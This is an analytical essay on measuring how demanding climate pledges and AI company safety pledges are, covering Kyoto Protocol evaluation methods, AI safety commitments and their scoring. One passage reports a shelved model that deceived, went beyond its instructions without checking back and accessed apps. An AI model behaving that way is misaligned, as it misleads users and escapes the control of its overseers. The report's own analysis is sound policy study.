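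The usual defence of a gradual formula is that no country can cut its emissions by more than half overnight. This is a good reason to give a high emitter time to change its power stations, but a weak reason to reduce the total it owes, because it could pay for cuts abroad in the meantime. The Tracker allows for this by separating domestic pathways from fair shares. However, its domestic pathways start from current emissions, and its fair-share ranges will reflect any bias in the studies it collects.

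Critics also object that equity formulas hide value judgments in technical choices. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* lists many of these choices, such as whether to discount emissions from long ago, which population and GDP forecasts to use, and how much future carbon removal to assume. The start date is partly a value judgment, and an analyst who counts emissions from 1850 will ask more of Britain than one who starts in 1990.

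The Climate Action Tracker presents its ratings as a way to compare targets with many interpretations of what could be fair, taken mainly from published research, rather than with a single definition. In *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States’ Mitigation Obligations*, Ritz (2022) calls the equity tool that the Tracker uses the best available approach for setting legal obligations.

Using many studies keeps the rating from depending on one researcher's preferred formula, but it doesn't remove value judgments, because somebody still has to decide which studies to include. In the two-country example with ranges, suppose a new study raises the top of country A's range from 80 to 120 Mt. The world can still emit only 115 Mt under the 1.5 °C limit, so A's threshold rises from 35 to 39 Mt and B's becomes stricter, falling from 80 to 76 Mt.

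The Tracker's supporters could reply that any alternative also requires a choice, and that a range at least shows how much experts disagree. The range does show this, but the one-word rating that most readers see does not. A government that objects to its rating should be able to find out which principles and studies would change it. The Tracker helps by rating each component separately, which shows whether a poor result comes from the fair-share benchmark or the domestic pathway.

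## Estimates of what the Kyoto Protocol changed

Analysts can use projections, cost models and ratings to judge a pledge before its target year. After that year, economists can also estimate what emissions would have been without the pledge, based on what happened in places that made none. The Kyoto Protocol suits this approach because it set targets for only some countries. Several studies find that it lowered emissions in countries with targets by about 7 per cent, but another finds almost no effect.

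### Building a synthetic country

The synthetic control method estimates what Germany would have emitted without Kyoto by using a weighted average of several places without targets, because no single country is an adequate comparison. It chooses the weights so that the average matches Germany's emissions, income and population growth before the treaty. The later emissions of this "synthetic Germany" are the counterfactual.

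Suppose a country ratified the treaty in 2002. If each country's emissions are expressed as a percentage of its 2002 level, a mix of 40 per cent country A and 60 per cent country B exactly matches the ratifying country's emissions before then.

| Year | Country with a target | Country A | Country B | Mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 92 | 80 | 100 | 92 |
| 1996 | 96 | 90 | 100 | 96 |
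| 2002 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2010 | 107 | 130 | 105 | 115 |

By 2010 the country emits 8 points less than the mix, so the treaty's estimated effect is a 7 per cent cut in emissions.

A gap of that size could still be due to chance. To check, researchers run placebo tests, in which they pretend that countries without targets also ratified in 2002 and build a synthetic version of each. Since these countries had no targets under the treaty, any gaps are mostly errors of the method. If many of them are as large as 8 points, the original gap is weak evidence of an effect.

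### Fifteen Western countries

*Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2017) applied this method to the main emitters with Kyoto targets and found "very little evidence" that the targets reduced emissions. An earlier draft, *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2015), gives detailed results for the CO2 emissions of 15 Western countries up to 2010. It leaves out Eastern Europe, partly for lack of data and partly because the Soviet collapse had changed emissions there so much. When Almer and Winkler used the method to measure the effect of that collapse, Poland's emissions in 2000 were about 42 per cent below those of its synthetic version, so the method can detect a large shock.

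The study used two control groups, one of richer countries without targets and one of US states, which had no targets because the United States never ratified. It also tested three starting dates: the treaty's adoption in 1997, each country's ratification (2002 for most) and the end of 2004, just before the treaty took effect. None of these choices changed the conclusion. With ratification as the starting date, the only significant reduction was 12 per cent in Belgium in 2005, and it didn't last.

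But the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Almer and Winkler counted a gap as significant only if it was larger than the gaps in all 19 placebo tests, relative to how well the mix had matched earlier emissions. With other countries as controls, Portugal's emissions in 2006 were 17 per cent below those of its synthetic version, yet five of the 19 placebo gaps were at least as large by that measure. Because the test couldn't distinguish this 17 per cent gap from chance, it probably wouldn't have detected a 7 per cent cut.

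Some of the mixes are also poor stand-ins for the real countries. Synthetic Britain was 55 per cent Singapore, and most of the rest was Macao, Albania and the United States. By 2010 Britain's emissions exceeded synthetic Britain's by 54 per cent of their 2001 level. Real British emissions had not grown, so synthetic Britain's must have fallen by more than half in nine years.

The US states generally matched earlier emissions better, but many of the mixes relied on only one or two of them. Synthetic Portugal was entirely Nevada, and synthetic Germany was 82 per cent Washington, DC. In 2005, emissions in the 14 countries that had ratified by then were on average 3 per cent below those of their synthetic versions. A year later they were 9 per cent above. Emissions rose relative to the synthetic version in every country except Japan, whose mix drew on eight states. Kyoto is very unlikely to have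 raised emissions in 13 countries within a year, so emissions probably fell in the few American places used for the comparison. Leaving out Nevada and Delaware, the two most heavily used states, hardly changed the overall conclusion, but the estimates for single countries are imprecise.

### An average cut of 7 per cent

Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, estimated that the treaty put the emissions of ratifying countries about 7 per cent below a "No-Kyoto" path. She used generalized synthetic control, a newer version of the method. It first uses the countries without targets to estimate shocks that hit many countries at once, such as a recession. It then uses the years before the treaty to estimate how strongly each country with a target responds to such shocks, and from this predicts the country's later emissions without the treaty. The method handles many countries together, so it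 gives an average effect for the group, and errors for individual countries partly cancel out.

| | Almer and Winkler | Maamoun |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with targets | 15 Western countries, one at a time | Industrialised countries as a group |
| Years of data | 1980–2010 | 1995–2012 |
| Emissions | CO2 | Greenhouse gases |
| Controls | Richer countries without targets, or US states | Countries without targets |
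| Result | No lasting reduction | 7% reduction |

Averaging makes a moderate effect easier to detect, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because Almer and Winkler also averaged their results and found actual emissions slightly above the synthetic path. The starting date is also an unlikely explanation, since Almer and Winkler tried three.

The choice of gases could explain part of the difference. A country could meet its target by cutting nitrous oxide from its chemical plants, and CO2 data would miss that cut. But Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, put CO2 at nearly 80 per cent of greenhouse gases. If CO2 had not changed, the other gases would have had to fall by about 35 per cent to produce a 7 per cent cut overall.

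The Kyoto targets applied from 2008 to 2012, but Almer and Winkler's data cover only the first three of those years. Maamoun's data cover all five, but they include only seven years before most countries ratified the protocol, compared with 22 in Almer and Winkler's data. This leaves less earlier data for fitting Maamoun's model.

The remaining possible sources of bias are the control group and the inclusion of Eastern Europe. Emissions in developing countries, which serve as the control group, were already rising much faster than in industrialised countries before 1997, so a model that doesn't fully allow for this will overstate Kyoto's effect. Including the formerly communist countries can also overstate it, because their emissions had fallen for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

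### The International Criminal Court as an instrument

A government that expects its emissions to fall is more willing to accept a target. Researchers can get around this selection problem with an "instrument", something that is linked to whether a country takes a target but has no other connection with its emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, used membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. Governments that favour international institutions tend to join both the court and the Kyoto Protocol, and joining the court has no direct effect on emissions.

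In the simplest version of the method, the calculation is

effect of a target = difference in emissions growth ÷ difference in the share of countries with targets

Suppose emissions grow by 6 per cent among court members, 90 per cent of which have Kyoto targets, and by 10 per cent among non-members, 40 per cent of which have targets. The difference in growth is −4 percentage points and the difference in shares is 0.5, so the estimated effect of a target is −4 ÷ 0.5 = −8 percentage points. The division is needed because membership raises the chance of having a target by only 50 percentage points.

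The 2011 version of *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* compares 40 countries' average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007. Emissions per person grew by about 4 per cent in countries with targets and 20 per cent in the others. Using the instrument and allowing for differences such as economic growth, Aichele and Felbermayr attribute a cut of about 7 per cent to Kyoto.

The key assumption is that court membership is related to emissions only through Kyoto. In the invented example, suppose the governments that joined the court also subsidised wind power, and would have done so without Kyoto. If the subsidies slowed their emissions growth by 2 points, only the other 2 points could be due to Kyoto. The true effect would then be −4, because the formula doubles any such error.

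Comparing each country with its own past removes lasting differences between governments, but new policies that members of the International Criminal Court adopted during the same years could still bias the estimate. Aichele and Felbermayr include EU membership in their model, but because they compare changes over time, this only accounts for countries joining the EU between the two periods, not for new energy laws in countries that were already EU members.

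Court membership is also a weak instrument by itself. The court variables score 4.33 on a standard measure of how well they predict Kyoto targets, below the usual minimum of 10. The main estimate therefore also relies on earlier population growth, since countries with fast-growing populations were much less likely to have targets. But many of those countries were industrialising, which could raise emissions per person whether or not they had joined Kyoto.

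Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, tested the court together with two other instruments, membership of the World Trade Organization and the number of Clean Development Mechanism projects a country had financed. The three together failed a statistical test of validity, but this doesn't prove that the court is an invalid instrument. The project count may be the invalid one, because countries financed these projects to meet their Kyoto targets.

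The most damaging result came when Aichele and Felbermayr, in their own checks, dropped all eight formerly communist countries and no longer found a measurable effect of Kyoto on domestic emissions. The smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect, and dropping only Germany, Romania, Poland and Slovakia left the estimate at 7 per cent. Still, the result supports Almer and Winkler's suspicion that Eastern Europe produced much of the apparent effect.

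Even if the 7 per cent estimate is right, the reduction may not have helped the climate. Aichele and Felbermayr also calculated each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making everything its residents buy, including imports. Kyoto did not lower footprints. The ratio of net carbon imports to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points, which suggests that countries with targets replaced some of their own production with goods made elsewhere.

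### Matching similar countries

Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso's main method was to pair countries that had Kyoto targets with similar countries that did not, using data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. Without matching, countries with targets appeared to emit 19 per cent less because of Kyoto. Matching on growth in GDP, population and CO2 reduced this to 10 per cent, and a further statistical adjustment reduced it to 7 per cent. Most of the original 19 per cent therefore came from comparing unlike countries, and better matching might have reduced the estimate further.

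Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso matched countries separately for each year, including years after ratification, which could instead hide part of a real effect. If Kyoto slowed a country's emissions growth in 2008, they would have looked for a partner whose emissions were also growing slowly.

The paper supports the comparison with a graph showing that emissions in rich countries with and without targets followed similar trends until the early 1990s and then diverged. But governments adopted Kyoto only in 1997, and most ratified it five years later, so something else must have started the divergence. The paper acknowledges that rich countries might have made the same effort without the treaty.

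Nguyen and colleagues report a larger effect, with ratification reducing CO2 emissions by around 9 per cent. They find no clear effect from the Doha Amendment, which set the second round of targets. They allow for countries ratifying in different years, which can distort older methods. However, because they count every ratification, including those of China and other countries that had no target, their figure is not an estimate of the targets' effect.

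The agreement among the four estimates, three of 7 per cent and one of 9, is weaker evidence than it seems. All four studies compare countries across the world, so a trend that separates industrialised countries from the rest could push every estimate in the same direction. All the evidence is compatible with either a small cut in Western emissions or no cut.

### The EU carbon market

The European Union set up a carbon market in 2005 as its main tool for meeting its Kyoto target. Governments cap the total emissions of power stations and large factories and issue tradable permits for that amount. Permits cost about €5 a tonne for most of the period from 2013 to 2018, which many observers thought was too low to make much difference. Bayer and Aklin (2020) argue in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* that a low price can also mean that firms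 need fewer permits because they have cut emissions in expectation of stricter rules.

One study used generalized synthetic control to compare the industries covered by the EU's carbon market with the rest of the economy in the same 25 countries. It estimated that the market prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions from 2008 to 2016, equal to 3.8 per cent of the EU's total emissions and almost half of the cut that its governments had promised under Kyoto.

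The average reduction in the covered industries was 11.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 5.4 to 16.9 per cent). The total reduction in tonnes was only about 7.5 per cent of covered emissions, presumably because the average gives small countries the same weight as large ones.

Two checks support the finding. Transport emissions, which the market did not cover, showed no similar fall. The effect also did not appear when Bayer and Aklin pretended that the policy had started up to five years before or after 2008.

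The size of the effect is less certain. Separate estimates for energy, metals, minerals and chemicals each show a cut of 20 to 25 per cent, about twice the combined figure. Renewable energy subsidies also reduced emissions from power stations but not from cars or homes, so the estimate of the market's effect could include some of theirs. Bayer and Aklin got similar results after allowing for renewable electricity production. EU law also limited emissions outside the market, and if those limits worked, the estimate is too low.

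### Why a policy is easier to isolate

*Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* identifies four problems that make treaties hard to evaluate: self-selection, spillovers between countries, early action by governments and a reliance on national totals. The carbon market largely avoids three of them. Individual firms did not choose whether to join. The market had a definite start, whereas Kyoto could have influenced governments from 1997, 2002, 2005 or 2008. The market also covered only part of each economy, so the uncovered part, under the same government and in the same recession, could serve as a control. Kyoto's targets covered whole countries, so the only available comparison is with other countries.

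Spillovers remain a problem because a steelmaker could avoid the carbon price by moving abroad. Bayer and Aklin therefore call their figure an upper limit on the global cut in emissions. They are somewhat reassured by the large emissions cuts in electricity generation, since power stations are hard to move.

Estimating the market's effect also doesn't establish Kyoto's, because the EU might have created a market without the treaty. Bayer and Aklin's comparison can't show whether it would have.

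Their result is still compatible with Almer and Winkler's, because a saving of 3.8 per cent is far too small to show up in a test that did not detect a 17 per cent gap in Portugal.

### What a measured effect leaves open

Even a perfect estimate of how much a pledge changed emissions would not show how demanding the pledge was. In a hypothetical example, two countries would each have emitted 100 million tonnes without a pledge.

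| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 80 Mt | 95 Mt |
| Actual emissions | 95 Mt | 95 Mt |
| Depth of the pledge | 20 Mt | 5 Mt |
| Pledge kept? | No | Yes |
| Measured effect | 5 Mt | 5 Mt |

A study of emissions would find the same reduction in country X, which met a quarter of a demanding pledge, as in country Y, which fully met an easy one.

Almer and Winkler found no significant emissions reduction in Canada, which fell well short of its target. Russia's target had no effect because it required no cuts. Trading also complicates the estimates, because the allowances Japan bought abroad do not appear as a cut in Japanese emissions.

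The treaty may also have changed emissions in the control countries. In the first example, the mix emitted 115 in 2010. If factories moving out of the country with a target had added 3 points to that, the true counterfactual would be 112 and the treaty's effect on that country 5 points instead of 8. If Clean Development Mechanism projects in A and B had lowered the mix's emissions by 3 points, the counterfactual would be 118 and the effect 11. Fernando and McWhinnie (2025), in *Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism for Emissions Reduction in Developing Economies*, study how the scheme's effect on emissions varied among developing countries, which most Kyoto studies use as controls. US states avoid the second problem because the United States took no part in the scheme, but they could still have gained factories from countries with targets.

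If Kyoto made every government take climate change more seriously, whether or not it had a target, none of these comparisons would show that effect. Almer and Winkler note that measuring the treaty's total effect would require an identical Earth without the treaty.

Estimates of Kyoto's effect also came late. Governments adopted the protocol in 1997, and Almer and Winkler published their study in 2017, five years after the first targets expired. Waiting may not help researchers estimate the effect of the Paris Agreement, because nearly every country has made a pledge and there will be almost no countries without one to build a counterfactual from.

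## Measuring how demanding AI safety pledges are

Companies that build AI models have made public safety pledges since 2023. Like a government with an emissions target, a company can keep its pledge by changing what it does or by promising only what it already planned to do.

### What the companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour, reporting what the models can and cannot do, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor these commitments.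 At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, nine of which had signed the White House list, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on risk management, accountability and transparency.

Some developers have also published their own frameworks, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023). In both, the company promises to apply stricter safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. The *Preparedness Framework*, for example, rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. It also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" threshold.

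A conditional promise requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold, so its depth depends partly on how likely that is. If a developer's next model has a one in four chance of crossing the threshold, and the promise would then delay release by 40 days more than the developer would have chosen anyway, the expected depth is 10 days. A developer could promise very strict safeguards and still expect little extra delay by setting the threshold where no model is likely to reach it soon.

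### Applying the climate yardsticks

Each of the main climate yardsticks has a rough counterpart for AI. The pairing below is an extrapolation, not an established technique.

| Climate yardstick | Counterpart for an AI safety pledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | Practice before the pledge | Practice might have changed anyway |
| Government's own BAU | Developer's own forecast of its practice without the pledge | A low forecast flatters the pledge |
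| Current-policy projection | Practice that laws or customers already require | Earlier pledges may have shaped the laws |
| Cost of meeting the target | Money, computing power or delay | The calculation still needs a baseline |
| Benchmark pathway | An outside standard of adequate safety | Nobody has settled on one |

Past practice is the easiest baseline to apply. Safety frameworks were central to the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs. That part of the pledge was therefore less demanding for them than for a signatory that had to write a framework from scratch.

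A developer's own plans would be more informative, but outsiders rarely see them. In February 2026 Anthropic published a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, which it described as ambitious but achievable. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it had met two of them by 2 April by launching several research projects on extreme information security and finishing an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards. A company that meets a goal within about five weeks may have been close to meeting it already. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's plans from January to tell whether the roadmap made any difference.

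AI laws raise the same cut-off-date problem as climate laws. Publishing a safety framework was voluntary in 2023, but Anthropic (2026) notes in its announcement of the revised policy that California, New York and the European Union have started to require frameworks from leading developers. A company that promised to publish one today would therefore be promising little. But the laws drew on the early voluntary frameworks, so those frameworks may deserve some of the credit for the laws.

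The burdens of safety measures are usually private too, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) is unusually specific about some of them. It reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also estimates that new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the model activity being monitored. Some of these burdens would probably have arisen without any pledge.

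The last measure requires someone to decide how much safety is enough. For emissions, the Paris Agreement at least sets a temperature goal that modellers can work backwards from. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry make "a strong argument" that its models will not cause catastrophes, but acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good one.

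### An invented testing pledge

A hypothetical developer promises to test every major model for at least 30 days before release. It tested its last three models for an average of 25 days. It says competition would have forced it to cut testing to 10 days without the pledge, but its largest customer has a contract that requires 28 days of testing. A panel of outside experts thinks adequate testing would take 60 days. Each day of delay costs the developer $3 million in lost sales.

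| Yardstick | Level | The 30-day pledge compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice before the pledge | 25 days | 5 days more |
| Developer's own forecast | 10 days | 20 days more |
| Required by the customer | 28 days | 2 days more |
| Cost of delay | $3 million a day | $6 million to $60 million |
| Outside standard | 60 days | 30 days short |

The developer's forecast of 10 days leaves out the contract, much as a government might leave an existing law out of its baseline, so the developer can claim to have tripled its testing. If the contract would have stayed in force, the pledge adds only 2 days of testing and costs $6 million, rather than the $60 million implied by the developer's forecast. Both figures assume that testing holds up the release. If the marketing department needs 30 days to prepare the launch anyway, the pledge causes no delay.

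But if the customer asked for 28 days because it had heard the developer was about to promise 30, the pledge should get some of the credit for the contract.

### What the scoring studies measure

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses. They scored all 16 signatories on documents the companies published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled disagreements. Scores averaged 53 per cent and ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI.

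These scores measure only the compliance that companies have documented in public. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the others and still score zero on them. This matters most for the security of model weights, where a company has good reason to keep some details secret. According to the paper's text, eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, apparently because Palantir's score is zero in the text and 100 per cent in the results table.

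The study also contains some evidence about depth, although Wang and colleagues did not set out to measure it. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them. Half of the companies had no models that produced either, and many earned their points without doing anything, so these points resemble Kyoto's hot air. Every company also got the point for reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model will advertise its abilities whether or not it has made a promise to the White House.

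The seven companies that signed first scored 69 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, this is the selection problem that von Stein found among treaty members, and a high score partly reflects which companies signed. Wang and colleagues recommend, among other things, asking companies to report whether they behaved differently than they would have without the commitments.

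The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence from public sources and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and three companies failed. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which concerns the control of very powerful future systems.

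This is mainly a measure of adequacy, like the Climate Action Tracker's ratings, because the experts judge whether a company's conduct is good enough. It also measures disclosure, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. The institute hopes the index will help people tell real safety measures from "empty commitments", but the grades, like the Tracker's, do not measure depth. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but the change alone does not show whether the company did less or the experts expected more as models became more powerful.

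The index compares some pledges with earlier ones and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

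Companies also report on their own progress. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes its progress on promises from the first two AI summits. Such reports can include facts that outsiders lack, but the company decides what counts as success. Salesforce, for instance, gave itself credit for paying people who find security flaws. Wang and colleagues did not award the point because the company had not made clear that the scheme covered its AI systems.

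| Source | Disclosure | Compliance | Adequacy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Only where public | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Companies' own reports | Partly | By their own account | No | No |

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA, attributed the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

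Measuring a pledge's effect requires knowing what the company would have done with the same bad test results and no pledge. OpenAI's plan to launch in a particular month, which it dropped, doesn't provide that baseline, because it shows only what OpenAI would have done if the model had passed its tests. The plan may still look like better evidence than climate analysts usually get, since they have to model what a country would have emitted.

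OpenAI might well have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even without a safety pledge, as any of three other reasons could have been enough. First, a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, especially when people are meant to leave it unsupervised. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model's main selling point was to be handling tasks without human help. Second, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it already had a new model to sell. Third, it was under scrutiny after a security breach that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

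It is also unclear which pledge should get the credit. The Preparedness Framework restricts models that reach dangerous levels of capability, but the reported problem was the model's behaviour. In August, OpenAI had said that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework and would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The "bar" that the model missed may therefore have been newer than the published pledge.

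An earlier decision has a clearer link to a written commitment. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. After that finding, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools, such as a web browser. This extra monitoring is more plausibly an effect of the pledge than the whole slowdown is, because OpenAI had begun tightening security immediately after the Hugging Face breach. But a company that suspected its model could break into well-defended systems would have had good reason to watch it more closely even without a framework.

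### Anthropic's pause commitment

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped this commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone.

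Its main argument is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This resembles the carbon leakage that Aichele and Felbermayr found under Kyoto, where production seems to have moved to countries without targets. The argument is strongest if rivals are close behind and would not slow down in response. If a pause would lead other developers or governments to negotiate, dropping the commitment also gives up that chance.

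Anthropic says the old policy changed its behaviour. It had to develop better filters for content related to chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the required safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls "reasonable costs". Some rivals built similar filters. If they were copying Anthropic, the policy had an even larger effect. If they were responding to the same danger, Anthropic might have built the filters anyway. Comparing the companies cannot settle this, because one company's promise could have influenced the others.

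Anthropic thought some of the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and cited a RAND report that called the strictest security standard "currently not possible". The company considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It could have kept a perfect compliance record by making the promise shallow, the problem Downs and colleagues described, but it openly withdrew the promise instead.

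The withdrawal is weak evidence that the old commitment was deep. A company has little reason to face criticism for abandoning a promise that does not constrain it, but Anthropic also complained that its danger levels had proved too ambiguous to apply. The withdrawal does not make the new policy deep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many observers now expect some effort from Anthropic but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

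### Promises that depend on competitors

The new policy replaces the old commitment with three conditional ones. If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their overall level of protection and delay until it has done so. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

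When a company's safety pledge depends on what its competitors do, their behaviour determines both what the pledge requires and what the company would have done without it. Suppose a developer promises to test its models for 60 days if all its rivals do the same, and otherwise to follow its own plan of 20 days. If all its rivals tested for 60 days, the developer would be under less pressure to hurry and would have tested for 45 days even without the pledge.

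| What rivals do | The promise requires | Without the promise | Depth | Depth of an unconditional 60-day promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test for 60 days | 60 days | 45 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| One tests for only 10 days | 20 days | 20 days | None | 40 days |

The developer keeps its promise in both rows. But a single careless rival reduces the promise's depth to zero, in the situation where an unconditional promise would require the most. Anthropic's second commitment has this structure because it applies only if every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety. Its first commitment applies when the company is ahead, which is also when a delay is likely to hurt it least.

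If two developers make the same promise about each other, they can both comply by each testing for 60 days or by each testing for 20. An analyst who knows only the promise's wording cannot tell which will happen. This is a version of Young's objection that a situation can have several equilibria, so there is no single no-regime result to measure against.

There is still a good case for conditional promises. In Downs and colleagues' model, countries kept deep tariff cuts because each knew the others would respond to cheating by raising their own tariffs. A developer that promises to match careful rivals gives them a similar reason to stay careful, but one that tests for 60 days regardless of what they do doesn't. This works only if developers can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions hold.

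OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has a related clause that allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Analysts can use that acknowledgement to identify when the baseline has moved.

### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

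A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so analysts can add up cuts from power stations and farms. AI safety has no such unit. Days of testing would not work in the invented case, because the developer could have kept its promise while reducing total effort from 500 tester-days before the pledge (20 testers for 25 days) to 300 afterwards (10 testers for 30 days). Tester-days would not work either, because one skilled tester may find more problems than ten others, and automated tests may find more than all of them. Unlike emissions targets, most AI pledges also concern procedures rather than results.

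AI has too few developers for the statistical methods economists used to study the Kyoto Protocol. In their placebo tests, Almer and Winkler compared each country with 19 others. If a treaty has no effect, the chance that the studied country will show the largest gap of the 20 is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. With the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the equivalent chance is 1 in 9, or 11 per cent, so even the clearest possible result would miss the usual 5 per cent standard. Most of the leading developers have also made similar pledges, which leaves hardly any to serve as controls.

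Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, but they cannot see how a company tests an unreleased model. OpenAI said in August that some of its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. Unless a company reports such a gap, its rivals and the public are unlikely to find out.

AI testing practices also change much faster than emissions trends. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, although it described several of the changes as minor. A baseline for AI testing could go out of date between one model and the next, whereas an emissions baseline may take ten years. One advantage of this speed is that a forecast of how a company will test its next model can be checked within months.

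### Recording practice before the pledge

These problems suggest recording the baseline before a company signs a pledge. A developer could deposit a dated record with an outside body, which could keep it confidential for a few years. The record would cover how the developer tested its recent models, its release plans, its safety budget, and the requirements that laws and customers already impose. In the invented case, the record would have included the customer's contract, and the forecast of 10 days would not have been credible.

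A developer that expected to sign a pledge could still understate what it already planned to do, just as a government can inflate its baseline. Test logs are harder to fake than plans, and plans written for another purpose, such as a computing budget, are more trustworthy than a forecast written for the deposit. The outside body should collect these logs and plans before the wording of the pledge is settled. It should also keep the original record when practice changes, because a later record may already include the pledge's effects.

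Companies could also record their reasons for important decisions as they make them. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the people involved could have noted which rule applied, if any, and whether they would have released the model without it. Outsiders could then interview engineers and managers separately, as Helm and Sprinz's research teams interviewed experts about acid rain. The answers would still be opinions, but careful interviews are more promising than statistics when there are so few developers.

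Outsiders are beginning to get some of the necessary access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, started in November 2026, in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess the company's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's policy calls for an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. The pilot is mainly about safety and the review mainly about compliance, but either could be extended to check what the company was planning before it made a pledge.

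The wording of pledges could help too. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal, say what evidence would show that a company has met it, and apply only to companies whose business it fits. Under the last change, companies would no longer earn points for marking images they do not produce. A company should also separate what the law requires from what it does voluntarily. OpenAI partly does this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further. If a promise depends on what competitors do, the company should publish its fallback plan and say which condition it believes currently holds, so that outsiders know what it has promised to do.
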